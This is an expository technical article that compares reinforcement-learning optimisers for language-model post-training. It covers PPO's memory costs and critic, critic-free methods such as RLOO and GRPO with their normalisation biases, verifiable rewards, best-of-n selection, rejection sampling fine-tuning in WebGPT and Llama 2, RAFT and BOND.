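PPO still fell short of the best trade-off after two million episodes. The project's main experiments used the same number, so their models had probably not reached the best trade-off either, although they were larger and most had other tasks. PPO's reward kept rising at divergences too large for the comparison.

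The plot suggests that PPO fell short mostly because it wasn't trained for long enough, since longer training closed most of the gap. It doesn't show whether another optimiser would have closed the gap sooner.

### Four models in memory

The first objection to PPO is that it needs a lot of computing resources. A standard implementation uses four models at once: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. Some implementations let the policy and critic share a network, which is why *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) refers to loading three or four models.

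The four do not need equal amounts of memory. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter in the usual half-precision format. A model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine also stores a gradient, a full-precision copy of the weights and two running averages for Adam. Huang and colleagues trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for which this arithmetic gives the following:

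| Model | What it does | In training? | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | 110 GB |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes | 110 GB |
| Reference policy | Supplies probabilities for the KL charge | No | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | 14 GB |

The total is nearly 250 GB, not counting the memory needed to process the text, and the critic accounts for 44% of that total. Huang and colleagues used machines with eight H100 GPUs, and for their largest model they moved the two frozen networks to ordinary computer memory.

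Developers can greatly reduce the memory and compute that the critic needs. InstructGPT paired its 175-billion-parameter policy with a critic and a reward model of 6 billion parameters each, so the critic added only about 3% to the number of parameters in training. DeepMind trained only the top 16 layers of Sparrow and shared the frozen layers below among the policy, the critic, the reference and the reward models, so all five models could run together in a fraction of the memory that separate copies would need.

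PPO also takes computing time for repeated sampling, policy updates and training the critic, as Liu and colleagues note. It needs new responses for each batch, but can take several update steps per batch. The technical survey therefore overstates the problem when it calls PPO sample-inefficient on the grounds that every update step requires new responses. PPO needs far more sampling than methods that train on a fixed dataset, but less than a method that discards its samples after one step.

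Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A company that has just pretrained a large model can easily afford that. An academic group that downloads a pretrained model pays only for the later stages, of which PPO may well be the largest expense.

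### Is PPO fragile?

The other common complaint is that PPO is hard to implement correctly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) is devoted to PPO alone, and the paper by Huang and colleagues lists 25 implementation details that must be right to reproduce OpenAI's early summarisation work.

Some of these details do concern PPO. For example, dropout has to be off, because otherwise a token's probability varies randomly each time the network processes it, so the ratios don't start at 1 and the KL penalties become unreliable. Implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to have mean zero and standard deviation one.

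However, most of the 25 details on the list have little to do with PPO. Six concern the dataset and ten concern the reward model. One of the most important is to use different tokens for padding and for the end of a text. Programmers often use one token for both, and because training ignores padding, the model then never learns to stop writing. Another is to give a fixed score of −1 to any response that lacks an end token, since the reward model has only learned to score complete responses. Any optimiser that trains on scored samples would need these precautions, so some of the difficulty people attribute to PPO comes from RLHF itself.

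With the details in place, Huang and colleagues got good results without much tuning. They used a single learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, and trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than those of the supervised models, which might have swayed the judge, but PPO still won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. This is evidence that PPO can be reproducible, but the task was narrow and the judge was a language model, so it doesn't show that PPO is always reproducible.

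Two of the runs with 1 billion parameters failed badly. Their policies moved about 50 and 85 nats from the reference and began omitting the spaces between words in their summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, yet both runs scored higher on the RLHF objective than the other runs of that size. PPO had succeeded in raising the objective, and the failure probably came from the small reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons. A weaker optimiser might have avoided the failure by making less progress on the objective.

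PPO's defenders also work on making it more stable. The technical survey describes a variant called PPO-Max and reports its developers' view that PPO works well because it limits how much the policy changes, whether through clipping or KL penalties.

### What the critic adds

The case for full PPO over simpler policy gradients is that it reuses samples and uses a critic to give each token its own advantage.

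Reusing samples is worthwhile when generating responses is slow compared with training on them. Sample reuse does not explain InstructGPT's success, because InstructGPT used each response for only one gradient step. A policy gradient method with a different baseline can also reuse samples if it uses PPO's clip, so the critic is more distinctive of PPO than the clip is.

A good critic would be valuable because it could judge tokens separately. If a long answer goes wrong in one sentence, a method that gives every token the same advantage penalises the good sentences too. Huang and colleagues plotted a trained critic's predictions through a response and describe the critic as a kind of reward model for individual tokens. They don't test whether its predictions are right, or whether the policy would have done worse without them.

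The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, as it did in InstructGPT and in Huang and colleagues' work. This gives some reason to doubt the critic, because the reward model has only learned to score the end of a response. Its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless, and Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative. In one example they mostly lay between −4 and −7, while the final score was 0.65. A new critic therefore badly underestimates the reward to come until training corrects it. Huang and colleagues still recommend starting this way, because earlier work found that it improves the first policy updates and reduces drift.

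PPO relies more on the critic when responses are long. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the surprise at the end of a 53-token summary counts towards the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.07. In a response of 1,000 tokens the weight is about $6 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice the final score has no direct effect on the first token's advantage. It can affect that advantage only through the critic's intermediate predictions. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes this dependence, but it also makes the advantages noisier and removes much of the reason for having a critic.

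Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, are designed to repair the critic instead of removing it. Their evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where responses are often very long and a program can check the final answer. These tasks are good for testing token-level credit because a long solution may fail at a single step and the reward is reliable. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where responses are usually shorter and the score comes from a reward model that may be wrong. In that setting, a more accurate critic would also predict the reward model's errors more accurately.

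## Online policy gradients without a critic

One can leave out the critic instead of repairing it. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argue in *Back to Basics* (2024) that RLHF needs a reward model and fresh samples from the policy, but not most of the components that PPO adds. They use REINFORCE, a 1992 method that is little more than the basic policy gradient, usually with a baseline.

### One reward, one decision

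In RLHF, each action adds a token to the existing text, so its result is fully predictable, and the reward model scores only finished responses. In most other reinforcement learning problems, an agent cannot predict exactly where an action will lead, and it receives rewards along the way. RLHF does apply a KL penalty at each token, but Ahmadian and colleagues don't consider these penalties meaningful as rewards for single tokens. They therefore treat the whole response as one action, which makes the task a bandit problem, meaning a problem with one choice and one reward.

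When the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is treated as one action, its reward $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the entire response. With a baseline $b$, each sample contributes $(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ to the gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training still adjusts the probability of every token. Unlike PPO, this method gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage and needs no critic to predict the value of a partial response.

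Ahmadian and colleagues also expected the gradient noise to be tolerable without a critic. A critic reduces this noise, but its prediction errors bias the gradient. That trade is worthwhile when the noise is severe, and earlier papers had reported that REINFORCE was too noisy for generating text. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those experiments started from random or weak models. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, despite its huge vocabulary, so they expected less of a problem with noise.

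They tested this by training Llama-7B on dialogues using PPO with different values of $\lambda$, which sets how much the advantages rely on the critic's intermediate predictions. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

PPO's clip was active less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of model and dataset, and switching it off slightly improved the reward. This shows that the policy moved slowly in these runs, so the result may not hold for teams that take many more steps per batch.

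### The comparison with PPO, DPO and RAFT

The main experiments used two preference datasets. TL;DR has 93,000 preference pairs for summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) have 112,000 pairs. The experiments trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on both datasets and Llama-7B on HH only. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the datasets' reference responses on 1,000 test prompts.

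Besides PPO, the comparison included DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, and RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy on the one with the highest reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) also samples several responses, but learns from all of them. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, so it still uses a critic.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
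|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 responses per prompt | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

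*Win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4.*

With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but removing the critic accounts for only a small part of these gaps. Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic, gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Switching from vanilla policy gradient to REINFORCE, which has no critic, gained another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. The rest came from RLOO's better baseline and extra samples. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a critic is unnecessary in this setting, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

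PPO's results also look too poor to represent the method fairly. On HH, the PPO-trained Llama wrote 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. A judge would probably mark down such short replies to requests for help, whichever optimiser produced them. Huang and colleagues trained PPO summarisers of the same size that had a higher win rate, though with a different judge, so PPO can probably do better than 67.6% on summarisation.

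The comparison with RAFT is more convincing, because both methods used the same reward model and could draw the same number of samples. RLOO with two responses per prompt beat RAFT with four in two of the three settings and came within about a point in the other. Adding random noise to the rewards also lowered RAFT's reward much more than RLOO's at the higher noise levels, because noise can easily change which response ranks first. DPO did better than single-sample REINFORCE on both HH tests but never matched RLOO.

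No people judged any of these responses, and the researchers didn't study over-optimisation, so the win rates show only what GPT-4 preferred.

### Five ways to set a baseline

The critic-free methods differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. REINFORCE can work without one, but Ahmadian and colleagues subtracted the average of all rewards seen so far in training. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

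ReMax generates one additional response by choosing the most probable token at every step, and subtracts that response's reward from the original response's reward. Its name combines REINFORCE with "argmax", the choice that gives the highest value. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReMax relies on responses being quick to generate, each token leading to a known next state, and the reward covering the whole response.

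*DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clip. *REINFORCE++* (2025) takes the average and standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts instead, so it can work with a single response per prompt.

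| Method | Baseline | Responses per prompt | Divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None, or the average reward so far | 1 | Nothing |
| ReMax | Reward of the most-probable-token response | 1, plus the baseline response | Nothing |
| RLOO | Average reward of the other responses | 2 or more | Nothing |
| GRPO | Average reward of the group | 2 or more | The group's standard deviation |
| REINFORCE++ | Average over the batch | 1 or more | The batch's standard deviation |

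Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 1. The response that scored 0 has an RLOO advantage of −1.33, because the other three average 1.33. GRPO subtracts the group average of 1 from the same score and divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.707, which gives an advantage of −1.41.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Reward minus group average |
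|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1.41 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The RLOO advantages are exactly 4/3 times the numbers in the last column. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, shows that with $J$ responses the factor is $J/(J-1)$, whatever the rewards. Including a response in its own baseline therefore only shrinks the advantages, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

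In RLHF, a baseline from the same prompt, as in RLOO, ReMax and GRPO, also cancels reward offsets between prompts. These offsets can arise because preference data don't fix a zero point for each prompt, so a reward model may score every response to one prompt around 8 and every response to another around 2. With a batch-wide average as the baseline, all the responses to a low-scoring prompt may get negative advantages. These errors add noise, but they average out over many samples because the offset doesn't depend on the response.

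### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages independent of the scale of the rewards. This is convenient because reward models differ in scale, but it also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 give the same GRPO advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 1, whereas the RLOO advantages would be ten times smaller for the first set than for the second. If the reward model scores four responses almost equally, GRPO therefore trains on the small and perhaps accidental differences as strongly as on large ones.

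When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation depends on how hard the question is. If four of eight answers are correct, the division doubles the advantages from ±0.5 to ±1. If seven are correct, it about triples the wrong answer's advantage, from −0.875 to −2.65. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because questions that are very easy or very hard for the current policy receive extra weight.

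The size of the extra weight follows from some simple mathematics. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, without the division, training follows the gradient of the average of $p$ over all questions. With the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, the target for large groups becomes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is

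$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The slope is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. A small improvement on a question that the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement on a question it gets right half the time.

This is a bias only if the goal is to maximise the average success rate. Someone who cares most about the hardest questions might want the extra weight on questions with low success rates, though probably not on those with high ones.

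In preference training, the division also upsets the balance between reward and KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* keeps the penalty as a separate, undivided term. Dividing only the reward part by a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same effect on the balance as reducing $\beta$ tenfold. The policy is therefore freest to move away from the reference on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between responses.

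### Dividing by length

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response. With an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.001 in a 1,000-token response and −0.01 in a 100-token response. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, so the policy learns to produce longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the averaging favours short ones.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and its responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that some of this growth may have come from the length bias, although many observers had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They also found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" in the responses of the pretrained model that R1-Zero started from.

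Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is then the reward minus the group average, as in the last column of the table above, which equals RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor. In their experiments on mathematics questions with checkable answers, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing longer and maintained accuracy, so the benefit was mainly fewer wasted tokens. With their final recipe, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs.

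The length bias also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by response length in every popular open-source PPO implementation they examined, including some that predate GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same fixed length. The PPO listing in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues also includes this division. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total length of all the responses in a group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that longer responses then have proportionally more influence on the gradient, because every token in the group has equal weight.

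### GRPO drops the critic, not the reward model

Many descriptions of GRPO confuse the value model, which it drops, with the reward model, which it may still use. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues states that GRPO "does not require an estimated reward model", yet the tutorial's listing of the algorithm takes the reward model's parameters as an input and computes a reward for every response. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) also write in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO works without an explicit value or reward model, although they define its advantages from rewards that may come from a reward model.

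GRPO drops the critic but still needs a way to score finished responses. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, built from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath base model. The policy trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each and one update per batch, and reached 88.2% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). In a further experiment, the developers retrained the reward model as the policy improved.

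However, the training data for this reward model came from a rule that checked whether answers were correct, not from human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* therefore kept the reward model from the standard pipeline but not the human comparisons, so it is not an example of RLHF in either sense. GRPO works equally well with a reward model trained on preferences.

### When a program gives the reward

The checking rule can also supply the reward directly, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the final answer to a mathematics question with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on test cases. This removes the need for the first two stages of RLHF, because nobody compares responses and there is no reward model to train. The optimiser can stay the same. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes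 RLHF, which trains against a learned judge, from RLVR, which trains against a program.

Replacing the reward model with a program saves memory as well as labels. By the earlier estimates for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it frees about 14 GB, on top of the 110 GB from dropping the critic. Many RLVR projects also drop the KL penalty, so they no longer need the reference policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that a rule for checking answers, unlike a reward model, works however far the policy has moved.

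A program that scores responses rewards only what it checks. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of DeepSeek's method that gives 1 point for the right format and 2 for an answer that fully matches the solution, with penalties for failing either test. Such a scheme doesn't reward clear writing, and R1-Zero often mixed languages in its responses. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developer returned to supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training in the final stages. RLVR and RLHF can therefore be steps in the same project and use the same optimiser.

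Even an automatic check can give a misleading reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for passing all the tests with one for the proportion of tests passed. The proportional reward provides a signal more often because it gives credit for partial success, but it did not reliably improve the final results for any of the three models tested. A program that takes a crude shortcut may pass more tests than one that needs only a small fix to be correct.

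RLVR also depends heavily on a good starting policy. If the policy never writes a correct answer, every reward is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. *DeepSeekMath* reports that training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the chance that at least one of many samples was correct. This fits Ahmadian and colleagues' argument that policy optimisation mostly adjusts the probabilities of responses a model can already produce.

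### The cost of several samples

RLOO and GRPO avoid training a critic, but they generate more responses to each prompt. Generation is often the slowest part of training, so sampling 64 responses to every question can add a lot of time. However, both methods learn from every response they sample, so they can use fewer prompts with more responses each and keep the total number of responses the same. ReMax gets less from its additional response, which it uses only as a baseline.

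Large groups may not be necessary for preference rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues found that going from two to four responses per prompt raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, and lowered the win rate for Pythia on HH. *REINFORCE++* tested a single response per prompt, with a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs, a Llama-3-8B policy and 20,000 prompts. The single-response method scored 46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt, and its policy stayed closer to the reference. If both methods went through the prompts equally often, GRPO needed four times as many responses for nearly the same score. The developers of REINFORCE++ ran this comparison themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable.

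When answers are checked as correct or wrong, a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong has zero advantages throughout, and the policy learns nothing from that group. This happens more often in small groups. For a question that the policy answers correctly 90% of the time, it happens to about 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of sixteen. DAPO leaves such groups out of training. The problem hardly arises in ordinary RLHF, because a reward model's scores are rarely exactly equal.

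The choice between critic-free methods seems to matter less than one might expect from the debate over GRPO's biases. Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and RLOO on programming problems, sampling 16 responses to each. They used each batch for only one update, so clipping had no effect and the two runs differed only in how they calculated advantages. With the all-or-nothing reward, GRPO's programs passed every test 40.6% of the time and RLOO's 41.0%, a difference equivalent to fewer than two of the 403 test problems. The experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on preference rewards, where GRPO's division by the spread of rewards might magnify a reward model's errors.

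Better baselines may still be possible. Huang, Sheng and Zheng derive the baseline that minimises noise. Unlike the average reward, it gives more weight to responses that have a larger effect on the gradient. Using it improved accuracy in their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, again on mathematics with checkable answers.

### One advantage for every token

The main argument for a critic is that, without one, good and bad parts of a response get the same advantage. These errors average out over many samples, because the correct steps in a failed solution also appear in successful ones, but long responses may require a great many samples.

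In the preference experiments, REINFORCE matched or beat vanilla policy gradient, which has a separate advantage for each token. However, the Llama models trained with REINFORCE averaged only 47 tokens per response on HH, so someone training a model to write long reports or proofs can't safely assume the same result.

*DeepSeekMath* provides evidence that finer credit helps. It tested GRPO with a reward model that scored each step of a solution, and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from all steps ending at or after that token. On mathematics, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked better than a single score at the end. The method needed no critic, but it did need a reward model that could judge unfinished solutions, which is expensive to train and may be wrong about individual steps.

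A critic is trained to learn the same information from final scores alone. The evidence for VAPO's repaired critic comes from long problems with checkable answers. Ahmadian and colleagues' direct comparison with PPO used preference rewards, but with short responses and a weak PPO baseline. Neither result settles whether a critic would help with long responses scored by a reward model trained on human preferences.

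## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

PPO, RLOO and GRPO convert a reward model's scores into advantages and use them to weight a gradient. A simpler approach is to sample several responses, rank them with the reward model, and keep the best. Its supporters argue that this gives most of the benefit of reinforcement learning without a policy gradient.

Best-of-n sends the winning response to the user and never changes the policy's weights, so every question requires n responses. Rejection sampling fine-tuning instead collects the winning responses to many prompts and trains the policy to imitate them, after which one response per question is enough. If n is large and there is only one round of training, best-of-n needs more samples overall once users have asked about as many questions as there were training prompts. Many papers call both methods "rejection sampling", so readers can't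 tell from the name whether the weights changed.

### What best-of-n does to the probabilities

Best-of-n draws n responses independently from the reference policy. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all n draws do, which happens with probability $F(y)^n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this to derive the probability of returning $y$ when no two responses have the same score:

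$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability $0.5^4$, or 0.063. It returns A or B if no draw is C, which has probability $0.8^4$, or 0.410. It therefore returns B with probability 0.347 and C with probability 0.590. The KL divergence of this distribution from the reference policy is 0.56 nats.

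Papers usually calculate this divergence from n alone. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses that it beats. The rank of a single draw is uniform, and the highest of n ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 4$ this gives 0.64, not 0.56. The integral assumes that every response is so rare that the ranks form a continuum. A common response covers a whole range of ranks, so the two policies differ less than the integral gives. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound.

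The formula can give a value far above the true divergence. If a prompt has only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, but at $n = 1000$ the formula gives 5.9. Charts that plot reward against the formula can therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, but not better. For long answers, where any exact wording is very improbable, the formula is nearly exact unless $n$ is enormous.

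### How close it comes to the optimum

To compare best-of-4 fairly with the KL-regularised optimum, we need to choose $\beta$ so that both have the same divergence. In the example, this $\beta$ is 0.722.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.528 | 0.560 |
| Optimum, β = 0.722 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 1.550 | 0.560 |

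Best-of-4 achieves 97% of the optimum's gain in reward over the reference. The policies differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, best-of-4 would return C just as often, whereas the optimum at the same $\beta$ would return it almost every time. Ignoring the size of the gaps between scores helps when a reward model exaggerates them, but discards information when they are accurate.

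Yang, Salamatian and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the closeness in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024). They first show that any policy that nearly matches the optimum's reward at the same divergence must be close to the optimum. In the example, the reward shortfall of 0.022 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.03 nats between the two policies. They then prove that best-of-n matches the optimum's reward as responses grow longer, provided the policy draws each token independently and the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens.

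Real language models meet neither condition. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes both by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward depend on short stretches of text. The result doesn't cover reward models that score a response as a whole. It also concerns the divergence per token, which can shrink to zero while the total divergence between the two policies keeps growing.

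Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two policies are identical for a one-step output. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by $nF^{n-1}$, and the optimum multiplies it by a constant times $e^{r/\beta}$. These agree only if $F^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which means the rewards have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. An exact match also requires a continuous range of outputs, so a model with a finite vocabulary can only come close.

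### WebGPT: selection against PPO

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared selection with PPO using the same reward model and human judges. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web through a text browser and answers questions with references. The team first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it both to provide the reward for PPO and to choose the best of 64 answers.

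Among models with 175 billion parameters, best-of-64 selection beat the imitation model in 68% of human comparisons, and PPO beat it in 58%. Combining the two brought little improvement over selection alone, so the team left PPO out of its final system. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

The comparison favours selection in some respects. Best-of-64 used 64 times as much computation to answer each question, and Nakano and colleagues found PPO somewhat useful when that computation was limited. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation models and best-of-n, so its scores may have been more reliable for selection than for PPO. Browsing also involves luck, and 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one. A chatbot that answers from memory would not have this advantage.

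The team suggests two reasons why the methods combined so poorly. Both methods optimise the same reward model, so PPO may already have gained much of the improvement available from that model. PPO also makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from.

Sampling fewer answers from a larger model was often a better use of computation than sampling more from a smaller one. The efficient choices at three compute budgets were the best of 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, the best of 16 from one with 13 billion, and the best of 64 from the largest.

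### Llama 2: selection first, then PPO

Meta relied mainly on rejection sampling fine-tuning for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, the latest model generated several responses to every prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta trained the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these responses. Meta also trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring ones, so they gained some of the larger model's abilities.

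Until RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. After that, it applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced. Rejection sampling had already improved the models considerably. By RLHF-V3, Meta's own reward models scored their answers above ChatGPT's more than half the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version won more than 60% of the time. Human raters found the largest model roughly as helpful as ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties.

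Meta's chart compares RLHF-V5 with and without PPO. *LLM Training*, an article in the machine-learning newsletter Ahead of AI, interprets the chart as showing that PPO improved the model. The chart is evidence for adding PPO after selection, but the PPO version also had more training, which may explain some of its advantage. The article's author also notes that a model trained with PPO and no rejection sampling would have made an interesting comparison. Without that comparison, Meta's results can't show whether the selection rounds were necessary.

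*Llama 2* describes the difference between rejection sampling and PPO as breadth versus depth. Rejection sampling draws many responses to each prompt from the same fixed policy. PPO as Meta used it drew one response per prompt, but each new batch came from a policy updated on the previous one. Repeating the rounds of rejection sampling makes this difference smaller.

When Meta repeated the process, it trained RLHF-V3 only on samples from RLHF-V2, and the new model was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds Meta added the best samples from all previous versions, and it reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept the selection step for its next generation of models, choosing the best of 10 to 30 samples.

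### Repeated rounds

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) turns this procedure into a general algorithm. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe three steps:

1. The current policy writes n responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward function scores them, and the algorithm keeps only those with the highest reward.
3. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the responses that remain, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

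The pattern comes from expert iteration, a game-playing method that Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. A tree search finds better moves than a neural network would choose on its own. The network learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next search. RAFT replaces the tree search with sampling and filtering.

Reinforced self-training (ReST) samples less often. It generates a large set of responses, then fine-tunes on progressively better subsets of them before generating more. This makes good use of each sample, but Ahead of AI notes that ReST has not been thoroughly compared with PPO. STaR, a related method for reasoning problems, restarts from the original pretrained model each round. The model normally generates one solution per problem, but for difficult problems the prompt includes the correct answer and the model generates the reasoning.

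*BRiTE* (2025) connects these methods to expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. Filtering the samples gives an estimate of what good responses look like under the current policy, and fine-tuning then fits the policy to those samples. In reasoning tasks, the hidden variable is the chain of steps that leads to a correct answer.

Repeated rounds can move a policy much further than one round with the same number of samples. Suppose fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-4 distribution perfectly, so the chance of scoring no higher than $y$ goes from $F$ to $F^4$. After a second round of best-of-4, it becomes $(F^4)^4$, or $F^{16}$, the same as best-of-16 from the original policy. Two rounds need only eight samples per prompt, and three rounds reach best-of-64 with twelve. In the example, C's probability is 0.590 after one round and 0.972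 after two. Nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference, so the developer has to control the divergence through the number of samples and rounds.

### Distilling and reweighting

Supervised fine-tuning on winners is one way to copy best-of-n into a policy's weights. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024, Google DeepMind) introduces Best-of-N Distillation, which instead trains the policy to match the whole best-of-n distribution. Its loss combines the forward and backward KL divergences. The forward term penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses that best-of-n would return, and the backward term penalises it for writing responses that best-of-n would rarely return. Fine-tuning on winners minimises only the forward term.

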